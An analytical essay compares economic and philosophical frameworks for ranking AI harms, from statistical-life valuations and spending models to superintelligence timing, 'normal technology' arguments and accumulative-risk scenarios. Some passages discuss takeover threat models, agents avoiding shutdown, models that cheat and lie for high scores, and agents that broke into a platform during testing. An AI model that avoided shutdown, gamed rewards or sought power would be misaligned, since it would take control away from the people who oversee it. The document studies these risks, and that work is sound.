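The value of a statistical life is the amount a population will pay to reduce mortality risk, divided by the number of deaths it can expect to avert. Suppose 10,000 workers would each give up $1,000 a year for a job with a yearly risk of death that is one in 10,000 lower. Together they give up $10 million, and on average one fewer of them dies, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, American agencies rely mainly on wage comparisons of this kind, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

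Now suppose a programme cuts every American's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points. At $10 million a life, its value is

340,000,000 × $10,000,000 × 0.001 = $3.4 trillion.

Americans should pay at most $10,000 per person for the programme, which would avert an expected 340,000 deaths. This limit doesn't count the benefits to people abroad or to future generations.

The method applies a price for small risks to much larger ones. At the same rate, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than most people earn in a year, and $5 million to avoid a 50% risk, which hardly anyone has. But a worker who takes a dangerous job expects her family to outlive her, so her wage demands don't measure what she would pay to stop everyone she knows from dying with her. The usual figure could therefore be too high or too low for extinction.

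### How much of national income

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied this valuation to AI, using Covid-19 as a benchmark. The United States effectively gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones gives the comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and few people think 4% was the ideal amount.

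In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for some years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. Five inputs matter most. The baseline values, with the ranges he tried, are:

- **Size of the risk without any spending:** 1% (0–2%).
- **Share of the risk that money could ever remove:** half (none to all).
- **Effectiveness:** spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that share (none to 99%).
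- **Time window:** ten years (5–20).
- **Value of a life:** $10 million, or about 180 times a person's yearly consumption ($5–15 million).

With the baseline values, the best spending is 15.8% of GDP in every year of the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
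| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of it | 12.5% |
| Window of 5 years | 16.9% |
| Window of 20 years | 10.2% |

Very effective spending lowers the recommended share because less money is needed. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn randomly from his ranges. The average recommendation was 8.1% of GDP, and in 65% of the runs it was at least 1%. But in 33% of them the best spending was zero, because the risk was small or the money did too little to reduce it. The baseline also gives zero if the risk is 0.1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective.

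These shares look much too high by the paper's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of a GDP of $85,000 per person for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to come from inconsistent units in the March 2025 version of the model, where the value of a life is measured in years of consumption but income covers a whole ten-year period. If both are in years, the best spending at the baseline is zero. Spending a full year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person. Even the first dollar, which is the most effective, returns about 40 cents.

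The correction raises the level of risk needed to justify spending, but the case for spending remains. With the units matched, optimal spending in the model is 8.3% of GDP if the risk is 5%, and 15.8% if it is 10%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His conclusion therefore holds for anyone who accepts those answers, but a 1% risk no longer justifies spending unless money reduces the risk more effectively than he assumes. He told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

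In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that even if the probability of doom is about 1%, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is colossal. But they assume that the payment guarantees a good outcome, which no available safety measure can do. Their figure is the most that complete safety would be worth, so we can't use it to decide how much to spend on research that might fail.

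### What ordinary government rules support

Jones's model measures the effectiveness of spending by what a year's GDP would achieve. The first few billion dollars might achieve far more per dollar, since so little has been spent on the problem so far. Shulman and Thornley examine a programme on this smaller scale and test it against rules that US agencies already use.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's probabilities for this century, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is steady. An American alive today then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

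Their proposed package includes vaccine prototypes, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value that cut as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
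2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit comes after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package passes the cost-benefit test, and about $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans alive today. With a life valued at $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which the two think more realistic, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

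The size of the risk reduction is a guess. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence, and they claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the guess easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. On their cautious figures, the package fails the cost-benefit test if it reduces the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

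The calculation also covers three dangers, and AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. Under the same cautious rules, that $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Under Jones's baseline assumption about effectiveness, it would lower the chance by only about one in 800,000. The two papers support very different budgets for the same danger, mainly because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk.

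Leaving out future generations also changes how catastrophes rank against each other. Ord estimates a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war, but only about a 0.1% chance of one from which humanity never recovers. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a good way to save people alive today but a less efficient way to reduce existential risk. A government that followed cost-benefit analysis would give nuclear war higher priority than one that cared above all about the distant future.

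A cost-benefit test that counts only benefits to present citizens wouldn't justify funding large refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, because the refuges would save hardly anyone now alive. It also wouldn't justify paying researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies. Spending $1 trillion to cut risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could share the cost.

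Shulman and Thornley think that governments should spend no more on preventing catastrophes than these cost-benefit models justify. They argue that voters wouldn't accept heavy sacrifices for people who may never exist, and that extra spending would achieve little because the best measures would already have funding. Safeguards also overlap. If safer laboratories halve the chance of an outbreak and better monitoring halves the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, whichever comes second removes only half as much risk as it would alone. Shulman and Thornley do make an exception for what citizens will pay out of moral conviction. If Americans would give $5 a year each to protect humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

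### When waiting also costs lives

The AI safety budgets above assume that somebody will build the AI, but people could also build superintelligence later, or never. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how delay would harm people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure ageing and most of the diseases that kill them. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during surgery but will soon die without it. He rejects the comparison of AI development to Russian roulette.

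In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it still lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

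The model behind the 97% figure considers only average life expectancy, so the figure shouldn't be read as an acceptable risk. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once, and his later models allow for this caution. The results still depend mostly on how long superintelligence is expected to let people live. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises an earlier model by Jones in which explosive growth alone justifies a risk of extinction only if people keep benefiting substantially from extra consumption as they get richer. Large gains in life expectancy can also justify the risk, since rich people may value another century of life far more than additional wealth.

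Bostrom then lets people choose when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to lower the risk, but some people die before they can benefit. If the risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a year's delay lowers the risk by two percentage points. In his model, 2.5% of people die during that year, and each loses an 80% chance of a very long life, so the expected loss is also two points. The two effects almost cancel, so the best delay is only about eight months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and rate of safety progress, including these. The figures in brackets apply if people discount future years of life at 3% a year.

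| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None (none) | None (none) | None (29 years) | 14 years (76 years) |
| 10% | None (none) | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11 years) | 14 years (16 years) |
| 50% | 7 months (7.5 months) | 2.6 years (2.6 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |

The model's short delays depend heavily on the death rate it assumes. It gets its average of 40 remaining years by giving everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. But 170,000 deaths a day amount to 62 million a year, less than 0.8% of 8 billion people. Most people now alive are not old, so far fewer would die during a delay of a few years than the model assumes. With a death rate close to the real one, the same formula lengthens the best delay in the 20% example from eight months to roughly ten years.

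A more detailed version divides the time before launch into phases. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence is built, because researchers can then test the system itself. He suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, for example by pushing the work into secret military programmes, and says his analysis on its own doesn't support any particular policy.

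This framework weighs existential risk from superintelligence against the risk of ordinary death, and the same people face both. Two people can agree about the probability of an existential catastrophe and still disagree about whether to risk it. An 80-year-old may not live to see a launch that comes ten years later, while a 20-year-old has more time to wait. Bostrom argues that the sick and the poor should also generally prefer an earlier date, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay.

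Counting future generations would change these models' results, because a decade's delay would barely affect them, while extinction would prevent them from existing. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care about their own survival should accept even more. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for it. In the online discussion of that paper, a critic predicted that people would quote its metaphors in favour of haste and forget its assumptions. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view, but that it might be part of a more plausible one.

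His model still supports spending on safety. If the initial risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best plan is to wait 9.4 years and launch with a risk of about 19%. If research removes half of the remaining risk each year, the best wait falls to 3.9 years and the risk at launch to about 3%. Faster safety research would therefore make the launch earlier, which helps the 80-year-old, and safer, which helps the 20-year-old.

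### Pricing the other harms

To rank C against A and B, someone has to price all three in the same way. Health economists value lost well-being in quality-adjusted life years, where one unit is a year in full health. Shulman and Thornley note that American analysts often use $50,000 per unit, a figure from the 1990s that would now exceed $100,000 after adjusting for inflation and growth. Suppose that losing benefits makes life a fifth worse for two years. Each claimant in A then loses 0.4 of a unit, or $40,000 at the higher price, and 20,000 claimants lose

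20,000 × 0.4 × $100,000 = $800 million.

The missing payments themselves add little, since the agency eventually makes them. The earlier assumption that losing benefits is a fiftieth as bad as dying gives a higher figure, 400 × $10 million = $4 billion. Neither figure depends on how much the claimants could pay to avoid the harm, which would be very little because they are poor.

A 1% chance that C kills every American has an expected cost of 0.01 × 340 million × $10 million = $34 trillion, equal to the cost of 8,500 to 42,500 harms like A. At the lower cost estimate for A, one certain instance of A outranks C only if the probability of C is below about one in four million. Unless its probability is extremely low, existential risk therefore ranks far above any single operational failure, even when the model leaves out future generations.

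The ranking is less clear when it is based on the return on additional spending. In the earlier illustration, a $10 million audit cut the chance of A from 10% to 2%, a benefit worth 0.08 × $800 million = $64 million, or more than six times its cost. Shulman and Thornley's package returns about 1.6 times its cost on their cautious figures, and more than five times if it cuts the risk by half a percentage point. So the audit can be as good a use of money as the package, although the harm it addresses is more than a million times smaller.

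Transformative risk is much harder to price. If it cost every American the equivalent of $10,000 a year for ten years, the total would be $34 trillion, the same as the cost assigned to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe. But cost-benefit analysis usually adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. If AI takes people's jobs and the owners gain more than the workers lose, the change counts as an improvement. The analysis leaves out the loss of political power because economists can't use wage differences to estimate what people would pay to keep it.

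## AI as Normal Technology: the argument for ranking present harms first

The economic models described so far require an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. In the corrected version of Jones's model, the United States should spend 8.3% of its GDP on AI safety if the risk is 5%, but nothing if the risk is 1%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, that nobody knows enough to choose between such probabilities and that governments need another way to set priorities.

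"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and predicts that it will matter as much as the industrial revolution did, so "normal" does not mean minor. The paper argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs, and that AI's harms will mostly resemble those of earlier technologies. It presents this as the median outcome, not a certainty.

### From invention to adoption

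New technology reaches society in stages, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the later stages are slow even when the first is fast. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products, such as AI code editors. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of that use through society, which may require new laws or reorganised workplaces. Electric dynamos made almost no difference to productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from dynamos until they redesigned their factories around production lines.

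Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still use decades-old statistical techniques. The health-software company Epic built a more complex tool to predict sepsis, which seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions relied partly on doctors having already suspected an infection.

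Narayanan and Kapoor think AI causes harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it. This matters for ranking because regulators, firms and users would then have many chances to intervene between a breakthrough and a disaster. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they extend the argument to AI that improves its own design, since better design wouldn't remove the obstacles AI faces outside the laboratory.

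The account fits firms better than individuals. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. Criminals don't have to wait either, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), where they base their argument about misuse on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Harm can also occur before deployment. OpenAI was still testing the AI agents that broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

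### Intelligence and power

Harm C, permanent loss of control to a superintelligence, requires a system with enough power to overrule people. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world, which also depends on money, equipment, legal authority and other people's cooperation. They also think that human ability comes more from our tools than from our biology, so better AI makes people more capable too. They argue that people can limit what a system can do without first making sure it has good values, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

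*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people using simple software at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If either prediction failed, that would count against the paper's argument. Paul Christiano expects otherwise about persuasion, which he lists in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) among the advantages that AI systems would have over humanity, along with hacking, robots and new weapons.

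The distinction weakens the inference that an AI smarter than us would be in charge of us. But external limits work only while people maintain them, and a company that gives its agents passwords, a budget and little supervision has removed several of them.

### What the autumn essay concedes

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His resignation intensified a public argument about extinction, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their newsletter with *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026). They regard warnings of extinction as sincere but wrong, and reject the suspicion that they are a marketing trick.

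Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the AI safety and effective altruism communities, whom they criticise, that governments drastically underinvest in protection against catastrophe. In 2019 an international report warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and put the cost of adequate preparation at $1–2 per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, most of which governments never carried out. Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in a worse state, because specialists there don't even model catastrophes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that swarms of AI agents might take over the whole internet, and they call this somewhat hyperbolic but worth studying.

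"AI as Normal Technology" rejects longtermism and a focus on existential risk from AI. It also objects to treating engineered pandemics as a problem to solve by aligning AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI amplifies existing systemic risks, meaning harms that spread through connected institutions. In their view, if AI makes it easier to design a pathogen, the remedy is to strengthen pandemic defences, which were already inadequate before AI.

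"AI as Normal Technology" does not object to multiplying probabilities by losses for pandemics, so it mostly disagrees with Bostrom about the values of those inputs and about whether a causal story is well enough grounded to justify a numerical estimate at all.

### Are the probabilities worth anything?

Insurers can price fire cover because thousands of houses burn every year, but existential catastrophe from superintelligence has no past cases, so its probability can't be estimated the same way. The Austin ML Journal Club's summary, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), gives this lack of data as the reason the original essay's authors distrust policy based on AI risk probabilities.

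Estimates vary. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed in The Irish Times for *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), compares nine expert forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity with a study of superforecasters and other experts that put the chance of extinction at 0.38%. She concludes that "we are clueless". The comparison exaggerates the disagreement a little, because the first estimate covers the period to 2200 and includes disasters with survivors, while the second covers only extinction by the end of this century. But estimates also vary widely within a single survey. Hanania (2026), in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom*, reports that researchers at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of a December 2024 survey gave 1%, 10% and 25% for extinction or extreme disempowerment.

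The disagreement among forecasters matters more for setting a budget than for ranking the harms. In the earlier illustration, harm A, the stopped benefits, would outrank C only if the probability were below one in 20 million, and all these estimates are far above that. Only a much deeper doubt could change the ranking, the suspicion that all the forecasters are guessing and the true figure might be practically zero. A budget, however, depends heavily on which estimate is used, as the change from zero to 8.3% of GDP in Jones's model shows. A commenter on Hanania's article thinks it shouldn't, since 2% and 17% both call for reducing the risk by several orders of magnitude. That would settle the aim of policy, but not how much of everything else to give up for it.

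*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a partial solution to the problem of testing forecasts of human extinction. Forecasters are usually tested by waiting to see whether their predictions come true, but nobody would be left to check a correct forecast of extinction. A project that involves the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock asks AI forecasters to estimate the chances of a series of losses, from a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to a tenth of the world's population. People can check the forecasts of small losses, and the results may help them judge the forecasts of large ones. The forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The method helps if large disasters are bigger versions of small ones, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, but it helps much less if a superintelligence would behave unlike anything before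 it.

### Choosing without a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it, over nonproliferation, which tries to keep most people from obtaining dangerous AI. When the future is uncertain, they favour measures that help whichever forecast is right. They would be wary of measures that help only if superintelligence is near and leave the public worse off if it isn't.

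Screening orders for synthetic DNA is an example of the first kind. Anyone who wants to release a pathogen has to obtain materials and equipment, even if an AI gives them excellent advice. Suppliers who check orders for dangerous sequences obstruct terrorists whether they use a chatbot or a textbook, and perhaps also a hostile AI that needs a laboratory. Kapoor and Narayanan make the same case for paying experts to find security holes in hospitals and power grids.

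An example of the second kind is a policy of licensing advanced models and banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It might delay a superintelligence, but if none is coming, it denies researchers and small firms useful tools and gives officials and a few licensed companies control over what others may build. Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that it would delay one for long. Nuclear nonproliferation could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and freely available models are at most a few months behind the best.

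Invented numbers show how the rule works. Suppose the two measures bring these net benefits:

| Measure | Superintelligence is near | AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | +10 | +10 |
| Licences and a ban on open weights | +1,000 | −20 |

Screening is worthwhile at any probability. If p is the probability that superintelligence is near, licensing is worthwhile when

1,000p − 20(1 − p) > 0,

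which holds if p is above about 2%. So a government that rejects licensing on these numbers is acting as if p were below 2%, even if it refuses to name a figure. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to keep probabilities out of policy. Every decision to restrict AI, or not to, implies some range for p.

Narayanan and Kapoor can dispute the other inputs instead. If licences delay dangerous AI by only a few months, the benefit of licensing in the first column might be 50 rather than 1,000, and p would have to exceed 29% to justify it. A voter who cannot estimate p may still have some basis for a view on how fast software leaks. The resilience rule is most useful here as a reason to fund the measures in the top row now, while people argue about the bottom row.

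Resilience has a practical weakness that Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe. It requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and firms to act together for years, and the American government is bad at that. A president can restrict a handful of companies much more quickly. Judging by the 11 pandemic panels, "improve resilience" may in practice mean that very little happens.

### Would an AI seek that much power?

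Someone who expects superintelligence soon still has to explain why it would take control from people. A common answer is instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all pursue it. David Thorstad examines this answer in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

Thorstad separates three claims: power would help with a wide range of goals, a wide range of agents would therefore pursue it, and they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He accepts the first. But he notes that money would help with many of his own goals, and he still wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. C depends on the third claim, which is much stronger than the first.

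The best-known attempt at a proof, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, counts the ways an agent's rewards could be arranged. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut itself down or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever has the highest reward. If four different rewards are shuffled among these four outcomes, a patient agent shuts down only in the quarter of arrangements where shutdown has the highest reward. It avoids shutdown in the other three quarters, and Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents like this would tend to gather resources at others' expense.

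Thorstad makes three objections. First, avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering humanity, and the conjecture that connects them is unproven. Second, the count depends on how one divides up the options. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a closed network of nine harmless states in which the agent counts sheep for ever. Nine of the twelve outcomes are then in Dreamland, so by the same reasoning three quarters of agents would choose to go there. Either the danger has an easy fix, or counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. Third, nobody picks an agent's values at random. A person can rob, blackmail or murder an old lady in many ways and help her across the street in only a few, but that doesn't make most people likely to attack her.

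These objections seriously weaken the theorem as an argument for C. Thorstad's response to the informal argument, that training will give AI badly wrong goals, is less convincing. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But a model that can state the right answer may still act differently when it has a task to finish. Christiano says current training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. Thorstad can reply that cheating on a test is very different from having the goal of ruling the world. He claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger, not that there is none. He thinks such doubts may make work on other problems, including poverty and climate change,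 relatively more attractive.

### Catastrophe short of extinction

Two contributors to Breakthrough Journal (2026) make a different criticism. They disclaim any special knowledge of AI but have spent years disputing predictions of environmental apocalypse. They advise readers to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind seemingly precise claims about catastrophe, and how the catastrophe would actually happen. Their main example is a 2025 RAND Corporation study of extinction scenarios. It ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although the war could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. Yet it found extinction plausible if an AI secretly produced enough powerful greenhouse gases. The contributors ask why an AI able to commandeer that much industry couldn't also make warheads.

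The example shows that a probability of doom can depend on details of the imagined scenario. It also shows that extinction is a strange threshold for concern, because a war that kills billions would fall below it. Bostrom would defend the threshold because survivors can rebuild. But for someone who doesn't count future generations, Breakthrough Journal is right to rank AI-enabled war and terrorism near the top. This criticism is a reason to rank extinction lower, but it supports raising other catastrophes more than it supports raising A.

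### If the proof comes too late

Resilience depends on recovering from attacks, and nobody would recover from C. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that when internet worms first spread, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and defenders caught up through better testing, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws. The technologist Ramez Naam favours wide access to AI for much the same reasons as they do. But when asked what would change his mind, Naam (2026) said in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that he would have to believe a single AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. If one could, a defence that improves after each attack would not protect against it. Kapoor and Narayanan counter that nonproliferation has a single point of failure too, since one discovery that makes models cheap to train could defeat it and leave an unprepared society exposed.

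Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50% and calls for a pause in development (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). He expects actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome, and the basic disputes about AI risk to stay open until it is too late to change course. According to Tom Reed's summary of an interview with Irving, all the evidence for the companies' safety plans comes from models that are still below human level in important respects.

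If Irving is right, Narayanan and Kapoor's policy of reducing uncertainty first loses much of its value, because the most important uncertainty won't shrink until after the decision is made. But his argument also makes his own risk estimate hard to defend. Главред's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language news report, quotes him as saying that he used to give a range of 10–90%, then decided it was more honest to take the middle. The midpoint of such a range mostly reflects ignorance, but it's still a better basis for a decision than an unstated assumption that the risk is zero, because other people can see it and argue with it.

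The speed of recent progress also makes the argument harder to defend. Christiano expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research, and puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. That looks doubtful now, given METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress. They also wrote that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because their view is about how slowly society changes. It has held up so far on the economy. The commentator Derek Thompson, who rejects their conclusions about safety, accepts that growth is average and American unemployment is below 5%. But if no advance in capabilities can count against their theory, there will be little warning if it is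 wrong about C.

### The three harms under this ranking

A rises furthest in the ranking because the safeguards against it work whether or not superintelligence is near. Complex statistics in a government office are the sort of high-stakes use that Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to control. A legal review in Jotwell adds that the essay's case against drastic measures doesn't extend to laws on present harms. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't put A above everything else. They would spend heavily on defenses against pandemics and attacks on the internet, which could do vastly more damage.

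On B, the concentration of work and power, "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI is unlikely to take most paid work within a decade, because adoption is slow and people will move to new tasks, including supervising AI. It presents inequality as the kind of harm to expect from a normal technology in a capitalist economy, and as a reason against licensing schemes that would leave powerful AI with a few companies and the state.

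Existential risk from superintelligence comes last because Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. It would still get some of the money, because defences for power grids and DNA suppliers would hinder a hostile AI as well as a human attacker. But a government that followed their ranking would not pause AI development to reduce that risk.

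## The accumulative hypothesis: catastrophe built up from smaller harms

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that ordinary harms from AI could add up to an existential catastrophe. Bostrom ranks existential risk first and Narayanan and Kapoor rank it last, but both rankings treat a stopped benefit payment and the end of civilisation as separate problems that compete for money. If Kasirzadeh is right, some work on present harms also addresses existential risk, which removes part of the disagreement over ranking.

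Kasirzadeh calls the usual picture **decisive** existential risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. For example, a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible might turn the planet into them. An **accumulative** existential risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society over the years, until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. Toby Ord reserves "existential catastrophe" for a single decisive event, but on the broader definition used so far, the speed of the loss doesn't matter.

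Some invented numbers show how harms that kill nobody could carry most of the risk. Suppose that every year brings a 5% chance of a severe shock, such as a pandemic or a major war. A healthy society fails to recover from one such shock in 1,000, and a weakened society fails to recover from one in 20. Over fifty years, the chance of permanent collapse is:

- **Healthy society:** 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.001)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.25%.
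- **Weakened society:** 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.05)⁵⁰ ≈ 12%.

Both societies face the same shocks. Whatever weakened the second one multiplied its risk by almost fifty.

### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh's main illustration is a scenario she calls "the perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its harms. In the scenario, AI runs much of the economy by 2040 and most household devices are online. Five sets of problems have been growing since the 2020s, and most are operational or transformative harms of the kinds already described.

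| Strand | Situation in 2040 | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Fakes and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible | Operational (misuse), becoming transformative |
| Insecurity | Networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, small laboratories make deadlier pathogens, and people can't tell whether a message is genuine | Operational |
| Surveillance and lost trust | Democracies as well as autocracies watch their citizens, who censor themselves | Transformative |
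| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth | Transformative |
| Rights infringement | AI systems single people out unfairly, and nobody has to answer for it | Operational |

Harm A, the stopped benefits, belongs in the last row. Harm B, the concentration of work and power, is a more extreme version of the row above it. The collapse then goes as follows:

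1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
2. The blackouts stop essential services, and financial markets that were already unstable crash.
3. People riot. Years of propaganda have taught them to distrust each other, which makes it harder to restore order.
4. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors because conditions have changed so much.
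5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, perhaps with AI weapons.
6. Civilisation collapses and may never recover.

The scenario involves no superintelligence. Its early steps are plausible, but Kasirzadeh gives no probability for the sequence. Her hypothesis allows for a modest trigger, but the trigger here is a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids, which would be a disaster even for a well-functioning society. The scenario doesn't show how much of the collapse comes from the attack and how much from the years of decay before it.

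### From lost work to lost control

Catastrophe could also come without a blackout or war. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of elections and consumer choice, but more because institutions can't function without people. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so firms need people as both workers and customers. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to shoot.

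Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. A belief that ruined the people who held it has tended to die out with them, which has limited how much harm any ideology could do. If AI systems write and spread most of what people read, such a belief might no longer need healthy human communities to survive.

Their argument extends harm B in five steps:

1. Firms replace staff with AI because competitors that do so are faster and cheaper. People stop training for jobs that they expect machines to take.
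2. Wages eventually collapse, though they may rise at first while some tasks still need people. Governments come to live on taxes from AI profits.
3. AI takes over much of the work of officials, police and soldiers. Strikes, tax revolts and refusals to obey orders lose their force.
4. The firms and agencies that have gained power use it to win laws and public attitudes that favour still more automation.
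5. Owners and ministers who insist on checking AI decisions themselves lose ground to rivals who don't, so they hand over the decisions too.

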